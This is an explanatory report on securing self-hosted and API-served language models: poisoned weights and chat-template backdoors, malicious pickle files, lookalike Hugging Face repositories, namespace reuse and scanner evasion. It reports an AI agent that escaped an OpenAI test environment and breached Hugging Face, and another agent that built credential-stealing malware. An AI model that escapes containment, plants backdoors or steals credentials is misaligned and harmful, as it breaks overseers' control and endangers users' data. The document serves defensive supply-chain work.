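# Security of self-hosted and API-served AI models: poisoned weights, model supply chains and stolen keys

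## What changes when a company runs a model on its own servers

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. Companies use such models to summarise documents, answer customers and operate other software. A company can send its text over the internet to a provider, which runs the model and returns the answer. It can also self-host, which means downloading a model that its maker has published and running it on machines the company controls, whether owned or rented. The two can look the same to people using the product, but the company has to trust different parties in each case, and an attacker has different things to tamper with or steal.

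Most of what a self-hosting company downloads is weights, which *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) defines as numerical parameters that encode what a trained model has learned. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. A model has open weights when its maker lets anyone download and run them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the stricter term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the full recipe for its training data. The company therefore usually cannot trace how the weights it downloads were produced.

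People mostly download weights from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload a model, and the largest is Hugging Face. The files often come from someone other than the model's maker. Makers tend to publish weights at full precision, and volunteers then compress them to run on cheaper hardware and upload the copies under their own names. Many of these copies are in GGUF, a format that packs weights, settings and a small formatting program into a single file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026.

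A model's weights have to be loaded into an inference engine, such as vLLM, llama.cpp or Ollama, which is the software that uses them to produce answers from input text. Other programs reach the engine through an API, an agreed format for sending requests over a network. With a commercial provider, each request also carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill, and anyone who has the key can use that customer's account.

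Self-hosting has become attractive because downloadable models are now close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated on 3 December that the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. It put the best American one, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

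### One request, three arrangements

An insurer might give its claims handlers an assistant that reads incoming claims, queries the policy database and sends email. A handler could then tell it to write to a customer and ask for any documents missing from her file.

Wherever the model runs, the insurer's own application sends it the handler's instruction, the text of the claim, the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model has no connection to the database and can only return text requesting a lookup. The application then runs the query with its own database password and sends back the result. The model drafts an email, and the application sends it. This small task takes several round trips between the application and the model, and each trip usually carries the whole conversation so far, including the customer's details.

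When an insurer uses a model through an API, its requests go to the model's developer, say OpenAI, with the insurer's API key attached. All processing happens on machines the insurer never sees. OpenAI does not train on the prompts or responses unless the customer opts in. By default, it keeps logs for spotting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval to have their content left out of those logs.

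A cloud host offers something in between. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, runs open-weight models such as Llama and answers requests through Amazon's own API. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, the host copies each maker's software into accounts that Amazon's staff operate, and the maker has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. The insurer now has to trust Amazon and its terms instead. According to AWS's *Data retention* guide, customers can set how much the host may keep, and Bedrock refuses requests to any model whose requirements exceed that setting. These terms can change quickly. When Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, the security firm Securosis found that customers could use it only if they agreed to share prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Amazon has since taken over the human review that Anthropic requires,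 and no longer passes the content on. Most models on the service require no such review.

In the third arrangement, the insurer downloads the weights, starts an engine and points its application at an address inside its own network. The application may hardly change, because engines imitate the request format that OpenAI made standard, but the insurer now runs every step between the request and the answer. A chat template, a small formatting program that ships with the model, turns the conversation into one long text with markers showing who wrote what. A tokenizer cuts that text into short pieces. The engine uses the weights to calculate probabilities for the next piece, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The server also has functions that a provider would not expose to customers. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed model servers, lists network commands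 in Ollama for fetching, copying and deleting models.

Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025) sorts deployments by who manages the infrastructure, so a model that a company installs on a rented virtual machine still counts as self-managed, while the same model on Amazon Bedrock does not.

The table below shows who controls each part of the system and who can check it. "Patches" are security fixes to the serving software, and "updates" are new versions of the model.

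| Item | Developer's own API | Open weights at a cloud host | Open weights on the insurer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer controls them and alone can examine them. | The host controls the running copy. The insurer can examine the published files but has to take the host's word that those are the ones in use. | The insurer controls the files and can compare them with the maker's. Nobody can read the behaviour off the numbers. |
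| Engine | The developer chooses and configures it, out of the insurer's sight. | The host chooses and configures it, out of the insurer's sight. | The insurer chooses it and, if it is open source, can read the code. |
| Patches | The developer applies them. The insurer cannot confirm it. | The host applies them. The insurer cannot confirm it. | The insurer has to apply them and can confirm that it did. |
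| Logs | The developer keeps its own on its own terms. The insurer sees what its application records. | The host keeps its own, within any retention setting it offers. The insurer can check the setting. | The insurer decides what to record and can read all of it. |
| Prompts | The insurer writes them and the developer receives them. | The insurer writes them and the host receives them. The model's maker need not. | They stay on the insurer's machines unless some tool or setting sends them out. |
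| Credentials | The developer issues the API key. The insurer guards it, along with its database and email passwords. | The host issues the key or cloud login. The insurer guards it, along with the same passwords. | The insurer issues, guards and monitors all of them. |
| Updates | The developer decides when a version changes or disappears. The insurer can test only from outside. | The host decides which versions to offer. The insurer can test only from outside. | The insurer decides, and can test a new version before switching. |

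The difference in the updates row mattered in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for eighteen days, according to the newsletter Silicon Sands News. A model stored on the insurer's own disk would have kept working.

In the last column, the party in control is nearly always able to check as well, and this is the real security argument for self-hosting. But the company has to do the checking itself. Palo Alto Networks, which has an interest in the point because it sells software for finding unrecorded models, points out that any developer can install a model on a virtual machine, while managed services let the security team see in one place which models are running and who can use them. An insurer that self-hosts without an inventory may know less about its own models than it would about a supplier's.

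### Code, instructions and learned behaviour

A downloaded model contains several kinds of content, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. The right defence depends on when and how the tampering takes effect.

Some packages contain code that runs when a computer opens the files. For years developers saved weights in pickle, a Python format that can run commands as it loads, so a hostile file can take over the machine before the model produces any output. Silicon Sands News reports that David Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, documented more than 100 such models on Hugging Face in early 2024. The best known gave an outsider interactive control of the computer. Scripts stored with the weights can do the same damage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes this risk in its account of the model supply chain, which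 is everything a model passes through before it reaches its users. The model may still give good answers while the attack is under way. At the insurer, the attacker would be after the server and any passwords on it.

A downloaded model also comes with instructions and settings, including a chat template that runs on every request and determines what text reaches the model. Fogel and colleagues describe an attack that adds fewer than ten lines to this template and leaves the weights unchanged. If the user's message contains a chosen trigger phrase, the template inserts the attacker's instruction before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, its output is identical to the clean template's. Across eighteen models, a hidden instruction to give plausible wrong answers cut average accuracy on factual questions from about 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, accuracy changed by less than two percentage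 points.

The same team tested this on a web-shopping agent, which has capabilities similar to those of the insurer's assistant. Their template was triggered by any page with fields for a card number and security code. In all four trials that reached such a page, the agent sent the card details to the attackers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. Four trials in a mock shop aren't enough to estimate a real-world success rate. But an attacker needs little once an agent has tools, since words that appear in its ordinary work can serve as the trigger.

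A model's learned behaviour is stored in its weights. An attacker who poisons the training data or edits the weights can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Weights cannot execute anything, which makes them safer than many people suppose, but they are also unreadable. A backdoor consists of ordinary-looking numbers among billions of others, so there is no suspicious line or function name to search for. Attackers can also use adapters, which are small additional sets of weights that adjust a larger model. A malicious adapter can change the model's behaviour while the original files stay untouched.

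A defence against one kind of tampering does not necessarily protect against others. The safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels, so loading a safetensors file runs no code from it. This makes it a good replacement for pickle, whose files can run code when loaded. But a safetensors file can still contain backdoored weights, and the format does not protect against a tampered template in the same folder.

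In 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a tool for running models from Python, let a template run arbitrary code on the machine. Developers fixed it by confining templates to a sandbox. Fogel and colleagues point out that a fully patched system is still exposed to their attack, which uses only the features that every template needs. They also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later took them down. The site's scanners look for malware, unsafe loading and known weaknesses in the files. They did not flag the models, because none of the scanners checks the instructions a template would give the model.

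Comparing the template with the maker's official copy would expose the swap but would not check the weights. Testing the model's answers checks the weights and template together, but a poisoned model will pass if the tests never include the trigger. Testing also requires loading the model, which runs any code hidden in the files, and that is a practical reason to check the files before testing the model's behaviour.

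A digital signature over the whole package covers every file, but it proves only that the files match what the publisher released. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from security agencies in eight countries, states that the check cannot reveal changes made before publication. The guidance therefore treats malicious code in saved models and poisoned model behaviour as separate risks, and also lists vulnerable AI software and weak third-party services.

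### What local weights cannot do, and what thieves still want

Model weights cannot by themselves send data from a company's network to the foreign laboratory that made them, because they are only numbers and cannot open a connection. Critics writing in Just Security in August 2026 accept that no data flows to China when the weights run entirely on American hardware, though they consider Chinese models dangerous on several other grounds. Many people still expect a self-hosted model to send data to its maker, and one source of that fear is the makers' own apps, which do send users' data to servers in China, as War on the Rocks describes. In the AI Security Ops podcast episode *Are Foreign Open Weight Models a Security Risk?*, practitioners attribute most of the problem to the software around the model.

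The software that runs the model does make network connections. By default, vLLM sends its developers anonymous statistics, including the type of graphics processor, the cloud provider and the model's architecture. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* page explains how to switch this off. Ollama can pass requests on to models in the cloud, so a handler may wrongly believe that a claim is staying in the building. The insurer has also given its assistant an email tool. A backdoored model cannot contact anyone itself, but it can output a request to send an email, which the application will carry out unless something stops it. Blocking outgoing traffic from the model server is sensible but would not prevent this, because the email leaves from a different machine that has a legitimate reason to send email.

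Self-hosting removes the provider's API key, and with it the risk that a thief runs up a bill on the insurer's account, but it often introduces a new key that can be stolen. Red Hat, which packages vLLM for business customers, shows operators how to start the server with their own key and describes the result as basic protection. vLLM's *Security* guide lists the server addresses that the key protects and many that it does not, including one that gives the same answers without a key and others that can pause the service or replace the model's weights. An intruder on the insurer's network might therefore be able to use these addresses without stealing the key.

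The application still holds secrets unrelated to the provider, namely a database password and the credentials of a mail account that customers trust. The claims in the assistant's logs are now stored on the insurer's own disks, and if the insurer has trained an adapter on past claims, the adapter file may contain traces of them too. Any of these would be more useful than an API key to a thief who wants customers' medical and financial records.

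## Choosing a download source and checking that the files are genuine

An engineer who wants to try a model often copies its name from a tutorial into a script, and the inference engine downloads whatever the hub currently offers under that name. This usually works, but when it goes wrong, the company has put a stranger's files on a server close to its customers' data, possibly with no record of what it downloaded. A safer routine takes a few extra hours per model.

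### From the maker's website to an internal store

The insurer's engineers should start at the website of the company that made the model and follow its link to the hub, because the hub's search results mix the company's uploads with everyone else's. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of an account name, a slash and a model name. Anyone can pick any model name, so only the account name shows who uploaded the files.

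Next they choose a specific revision. Hugging Face keeps each model in a version-controlled repository, and the publisher can replace files at any time without changing the address. Each saved state has a 40-character ID calculated from its contents. A script that requests "main" gets the newest state, while one that requests an ID gets that exact state or an error message.

The engineers download the chosen revision to an isolated machine and calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, for every file. A SHA-256 hash, the usual kind, is 64 characters long whatever the file's size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. The engineers compare the hashes with the maker's published values and save the list where the people who run the model server cannot edit it. They also verify the maker's signature if the release has one.

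Finally, they copy the files to a store inside the company and block the model servers from fetching models from anywhere else. Otherwise, an engine that cannot find a model locally may download it by name, without the earlier checks. New versions go through the same steps.

### What a hash, a signature and a provenance record prove

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the engineers take the reference hash from the same web page as the file, anyone who controls that page can change both. A hash from the maker's own site or from a colleague's download last month is therefore better evidence that the file is genuine.

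A signature ties the files to an identity. The maker hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes, so a user can check that nothing has changed since. Google (2025) announced a model-signing tool meant to let users verify that they have "exactly the model that was created by the developers". The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which introduces the same tool, shows the user typing in a claimed identity for the program to check. If an engineer copies that identity from a fraudster's page, the check will pass because the fraudster did sign the files.

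That limit matters in cases like PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which the French company Mithril Security altered an open model to state a falsehood and uploaded it under a name almost identical to the maker's. Google (2023) argued that if signing were in general use, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to whoever tampered with it. Traceability helps an investigator, but it helps the victim only if someone checks the signer's name before using the model.

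A provenance record describes the inputs, process and system that produced a file. Google proposed making these records for models with SLSA, a specification that software companies use to document how they build programs. SLSA suits models less well because other people can often rebuild an ordinary program and compare the results, whereas training a large model is expensive and rarely produces the same weights twice. People who download a model therefore mostly have to trust its signed provenance record.

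None of the three shows that a model is harmless, since a maker can unknowingly hash, sign and document a poisoned one.

Signatures are also scarce. In June 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the model-signing specification of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. NVIDIA is the clearest case of a major publisher using it throughout. According to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle hub as an adopter, though HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped write the specification, described the Kaggle work as a prototype.

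Nobody appears to have counted the other publishers that sign their models, and some may sign without announcing it. Verma and Patel, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, found in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* that models are rarely signed and that users rarely enforce hash checks. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has published a guide that sets out maturity levels for adopting signing, with NVIDIA as its example. For now, the insurer should expect most models it considers to be unsigned, and expect to rely on hashes and the maker's account name.

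### Lookalikes and abandoned names

Most known attacks on people who download models need no break-in. The attacker uploads something with a plausible name and waits.

In October 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face under seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 model and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The campaign began in September. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave, but another 19 repositories appeared a few days later.

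Together the fakes drew more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from a single repository. That repository contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine. The script ran if the user had turned on a setting that lets a model's own code execute. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not catch it. One copy was still online when the news came out, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings.

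Pluto's researchers warned against counting each download as an infected server. They estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, which may mean that far fewer than 28,000 machines did any mining. The popular fake was hosted under an account called MENXIANGYU, so checking the account name would have exposed it.

One attacker copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, including its description, added a program that stole passwords, and published it under a convincing account name, Open-OSS. According to longform.social, the copy reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which investigated, thought these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Popularity is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker can probably buy downloads and likes.

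On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing a fake Llama model whose files held a password stealer instead of weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). If an agent can produce fakes this easily, Hugging Face will not keep them off the hub by removing them one account at a time.

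A correct name can also come under someone else's control. In 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described this problem as Model Namespace Reuse. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the name can become free for someone else to register. The new owner can then put any files at the address, which old scripts and tutorials still point to. When a model is transferred to another account, the hub redirects the old address to the new one, but anyone who later registers the old account name takes over that traffic. Unit 42 showed that the problem also affected the model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, which had listed models from accounts that no longer existed.

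A fixed revision gives good protection here. The new owner's repository will not contain the old revision, so a script that specifies its ID should fail. If the script specifies only the repository's name, it will download the stranger's files. An engineer who sees such an error should find out why the revision is missing before switching to a newer one.

### Stolen accounts and altered copies

A thief with a publisher's password or access token can replace files under the publisher's real name, so a correct address doesn't prove that the files are genuine. In 2024 Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored in Spaces, the part of the site where they host applications. According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, the company then abolished tokens shared by a whole organisation, which made activity easier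 to trace, and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens.

A company that pinned its model to a specific revision before such a theft keeps the good files. A company that first downloads the model afterwards has no earlier hash to compare, and a signature would help only if the maker keeps its signing identity separate from its hub account. If the new version isn't urgent, waiting a week or two gives other people time to notice a problem.

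The compressed copies that volunteers upload carry a risk even when nobody steals an account. Other volunteers remove a model's safety training. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" were on Hugging Face in July 2026. An insurer has little use for those models, but they show how many people can handle a file before someone downloads it.

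*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. One was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name suggests that Alibaba made the model, a second party removed its safeguards, and somebody then repackaged it. The account that uploaded this version, Mir2k, had attached Windows malware to the end of the file, which inference engines never read.

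ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the malware lay dormant until 26 November, when the uploader changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the malware. A company that had pinned an earlier revision would not have received the new template, but it would still have had the malware on its disk, because pinning preserves all the files in that revision.

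The low rate of five in more than three million covers only malware and hostile templates in GGUF files. It does not cover Pluto's fakes, which worked through Python scripts, and a scan of this kind cannot detect a backdoor in the weights themselves. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by downloading the maker's full-precision weights and compressing them itself, or by using a compressed version from the maker's own account.

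### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

All of this assumes the hub passes on publishers' files unchanged. In July 2026 an AI agent that had escaped from an OpenAI test environment broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It verified that its own software packages and container images were clean, and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

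Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The Italian technology company noze summarised the damage in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The confirmed access covered five datasets with solutions to cybersecurity challenges. The agent had also gained write access to source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes, and the published packages matched their expected hashes. Models on the site were unaffected.

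Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder altered model files, and there is no good reason to think it did. But the 16 July statement did not address whether any of the stolen credentials would have allowed it to. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same distinction about the company's software, noting that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the intruder had no write access. noze also pointed out in July that the detailed account came from the victim and that no outside investigator had yet confirmed it.

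A customer that has its own list of hashes from before 9 July, when the intrusion began, can download the same revision again and compare the hashes. Without such a list, it can only check the hub's files against the hub's own hashes, which is weak evidence if the hub itself is in doubt.

NVIDIA confirmed in September that it was buying Hugging Face, and its chief executive promised to keep the platform open to rival models, clouds and chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*). Reuters has since reported that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The purchase had not closed as of 4 December, and NVIDIA is aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia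 Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). A change of owner would not affect files that the insurer already holds in its own store.

### How flagged models spread

Hubs put warnings on suspicious models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Most of these flags were public. The researchers searched for the models' exact names in code on GitHub and traced which other models, software packages and hosted applications used them.

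| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Models fine-tuned from them | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Applications on Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Protect AI's database lists a small text classifier called distilbert-student, for example, as able to run code when a program loads it. The model has had more than 655,000 downloads, and its name appears in 449 GitHub repositories. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which have moved to the safer safetensors format.

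The flags and repository references can overstate the risk, because a flag does not prove malice and a repository can name a model that nobody loads. The most-referenced item on the list is a Hugging Face test file that developers mainly use in automated tests. The count of descendants, however, is probably too low, because it depends on uploaders declaring which model they started from.

The team then analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories, leaving out test code, and extracted the most common ways in which programs handled a flagged model. They found no check of where the model had come from in any of those patterns, and some developers had explicitly allowed the model's own code to run. The method picks out frequent patterns, so it could miss the occasional careful project, and it would not detect a company that checks hashes in a separate step before its application starts.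 Still, the result suggests that checking is probably uncommon.

### The insurer's download record

The record below is for an invented model and maker. The first hash check fails for an innocent reason, as such checks often do.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Official source | The hub's search page lists eleven repositories with the model's name. The maker's website links to one of them. The engineers ignore the other ten. |
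| Account | The account name matches the maker's website. The address does not redirect from an older name. |
| Revision | The engineers choose the state of 12 November and write down its full ID. |
| Hashes, first attempt | 21 of 22 files match the maker's list. The chat template differs. The script had asked for "main", and the maker edited the template on 19 November. |
| Hashes, second attempt | The script now asks for the fixed ID. All 22 files match. |
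| Signature | The maker has not published one. The hashes also match the maker's upload on a second hub. Proof of identity rests on the maker's website and accounts. |
| Provenance | The maker names the model it started from but not the training data. The engineers have nothing to verify. |
| Warnings | The hub shows none for this model or for the one it started from. |
| Internal copy | The engineers save the files as read-only. A test download from the model server to the hub fails, as it should. |
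| Status | Files match the maker's release. Nobody has opened them yet, and the model has no approval for use. |

The insurer should keep an entry like this for every model it holds, including adapters and any compressed versions it makes. Each entry should give that version's own hashes and the files it came from. Verma and Patel propose a similar standard record that adds the software the model depends on and the results of behavioural tests. The insurer also needs to record who approved the model and which servers run it.

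If a researcher later reports that a release was malicious, a security team with this inventory can search for its hashes and list the affected servers within minutes. Searching by name would miss renamed copies. Compressed versions have different hashes from the original, so the team also has to trace them through the notes on where each file came from.

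## Opening model files without running hidden code or instructions

The insurer's engineers now have 22 files that match the maker's release, and nobody has opened them. With some formats, loading a model is closer to running a program than to reading a document.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python's pickle format can save almost any object in a running program and rebuild it later. A pickle file does this by storing a list of instructions, which a small interpreter in Python carries out in order. One instruction fetches a function by name from the libraries on the machine, and another calls it with arguments from the file. An ordinary model file uses these two instructions to set up a table and fill it with weights. A hostile file can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands.

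*The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that pickle became the usual way to share models after 2018, when the neural-network library PyTorch adopted it. It is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so the insurer will meet the format even if it uses only models from well-known makers.

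Since version 2.6, PyTorch has opened pickle files in a restricted mode unless the user turns it off. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) explains that this weights-only mode accepts tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights) and simple values such as text and whole numbers. If a file tries to import other functions as it loads, PyTorch blocks the import and raises an error.

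The restriction also gets in the way of ordinary work. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a test in which the restriction rejected 219 of 1,496 Hugging Face models because they used functions missing from its list. The quickest way past the error is to switch the restriction off, and some makers' instructions require this. Some software switches it off automatically. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's NeMo toolkit does this to keep its own files loading. They reported two unsafe loading routes in NeMo, and NVIDIA fixed one but postponed fixing the other for a year because the fix would have made the application unusable. Engineers who upgrade PyTorch therefore also have to check how the libraries built on it load files.

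Pradhan and colleagues believe their attack is the first to get past weights-only loading. The attacker replaces one of the approved functions on the victim's machine, so the restricted loader calls a hostile version under a trusted name. Weights-only loading stopped 39 of 1,000 model files that used this attack. But the victim must first install the attacker's Python package, and an attacker who has achieved that hardly needs the model file. The result is more useful as a warning about the lists of extra packages that some repositories ask users to install. The team found 31 such lists among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories.

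### Formats that hold only data

A safetensors file begins with a table giving each tensor's name, shape and position, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory and has no interpreter for instructions, so the file cannot make it fetch or call anything. The loader also rejects a file whose listed tensors do not exactly fill the space after the table, as Düzgün notes, so no program can be hidden at the end.

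Not every data format is safe. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a safer way to share models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. Both libraries save whole models as JSON, a plain-text format that cannot run code by itself. But they look up functions by name to turn the JSON back into working Python objects, much as pickle does. The team found six ways to make this process run an attacker's code.

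Keras has a setting called safe mode, on by default, which is meant to block code hidden in a model. One hostile file ran a system command with safe mode on, and another turned safe mode off from inside the file. Keras also ignored the setting without warning whenever a file was in its older format. Skops instead asks the user to approve unfamiliar types before loading. Two of its flaws let a file present a harmless type for approval while the library used something else. The third made Skops switch silently to a pickle-based loader while preparing a model's documentation page.

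The maintainers have fixed all six. During the exchange, Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, summing up its view as "models are code". That is true of files that describe a whole working model. A safetensors file avoids the problem because it describes only numbers, not working objects, so the inference engine has to get the model's structure elsewhere.

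### Code that comes with the model

For a popular design, the code that defines the model's structure is already in the engine or in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. A new design may not be in the library yet, so its maker puts Python files in the repository and names them in the model's configuration file. Transformers runs those files if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. The files run with all the permissions of the user's account before the loader reads any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors doesn't protect against malicious code in them.

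The fake Llama model that JFrog found on 24 November 2026 used this route. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's findings, the AI agent behind it had added two fallbacks: a pair of pickle files with the same payload, and a chat template that tried to break out of its sandbox. PyTorch's default setting blocks the pickle files. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox that blocks the escape attempt, but some inference servers run templates without a sandbox. The main defence against the custom code at loading time was the user's decision not to allow it.

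The payload collected the settings of the container it was running in, where many servers keep their passwords, along with the access token for the surrounding cluster of machines. It then saved this data as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. To a firewall, that upload looks like traffic to a site the server may visit every day. A company whose loading machines need Hugging Face can let them download from it but block them from writing to it. The insurer has cut its model servers off from Hugging Face entirely, so this payload could not have sent out anything it stole from them.

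JFrog knows so much about the agent because the agent stole its own data. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it tested the model on its own machine and published its own OpenAI key and database password. The agent was running on GPT-5.4 inside an attack tool called ARTEX, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning on that model, which had no pickle file for a pickle scanner to check.

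The insurer's simplest rule is to leave `trust_remote_code` off and wait for the library to support a new model design. If the insurer can't wait, an engineer has to read the Python files, pin the revision so that they can't change, and run the model in an environment that contains no passwords.

Even with the option off, a flaw in a library, such as those found in Skops, can run code that nobody approved. Hugging Face traced a July 2026 intrusion into its own servers to a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its processing machines in two ways. One used a loader that accepts outside scripts, and the other used a value in the dataset's configuration that the software processed as a template. A setting that blocks scripts would not necessarily have stopped the second. From that machine, the intruder collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The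 machine that first opens untrusted files should therefore hold no credentials and have no route to important systems, whatever options the engineer has set.

### How scanners decide, and what they miss

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it. Most pickle scanners check the names of the functions a file uses against a list. A blocklist contains functions known to be dangerous, and the scanner flags any file that uses one. Blocklists miss some attacks because thousands of functions in ordinary Python libraries can do dangerous things indirectly, and nobody has listed them all. An allowlist contains functions known to be safe, and the scanner flags everything else. That catches more attacks, but it also flags legitimate models, which use many unlisted functions, and the list is never finished because libraries keep adding new ones. PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses,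 combines the two and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list. Liu and colleagues doubt that most users can, since many of the functions they misused have innocent-sounding names.

In 2025 tests, they found 22 routes by which five common libraries end up running a pickle, for instance when it sits inside a compressed archive, and tried an obviously hostile command in each. All four scanners missed 19 of the routes entirely, and the best scanner handled the other three only in part. Seven of nine files designed to make a scanner stop with an error got past all four. The team also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of these, and the others missed nearly all of them. Protect AI has updated its scanner in response, so the exact figures are out of date. The cause is harder to fix, because a scanner that looks for pickles in its own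 way will sometimes look in different places from the library that loads them.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face, a case it named nullifAI. Loading their pickle files ran the payload and then failed with an error, and the site's scanner did not flag them. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

Two studies from 2026 tested some of the same tools, with results that seem to contradict each other.

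| Tool | How it decides | Hostile files caught by Pradhan and colleagues' count | Harmless files flagged, same test | Hostile files caught by Qin and colleagues' count | Harmless files flagged, same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Blocklist and allowlist | 0% | 0% | 100% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 0% | 0% | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 100% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
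| Weights-only loading | Allowlist, applied while loading | 68.0% | 1.8% | not tested | not tested |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file and watches it | 89.4% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | Language model judges what the file does | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

PickleScan caught none of the hostile files in Pradhan and colleagues' test and all of them in Qin and colleagues' test, mostly because the files were different. A scanner can be good at recognising known attacks and still fail against one written to evade it. Pradhan and colleagues made 3,000 files specifically to get past scanners, a thousand for each of three attacks. All three attacks rely on something besides the model file, such as an extra package or an accompanying script, and two of them also need the user to have turned off weights-only loading. Qin and colleagues used 92 hostile files, which included known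 attacks and a few new ones.

PickleScan's perfect record on harmless files in the first test is also somewhat suspect, because the researchers had picked those files partly by checking that Hugging Face's scanners, including its version of PickleScan, had not flagged them. The 28.7% in the other study is probably closer to what an engineer would see. Fickling's results look excellent only because it flagged nearly every file. ModelTracer gave the best balance in the first test, but it has to run the file to monitor it, so it belongs on a machine the company is prepared to lose.

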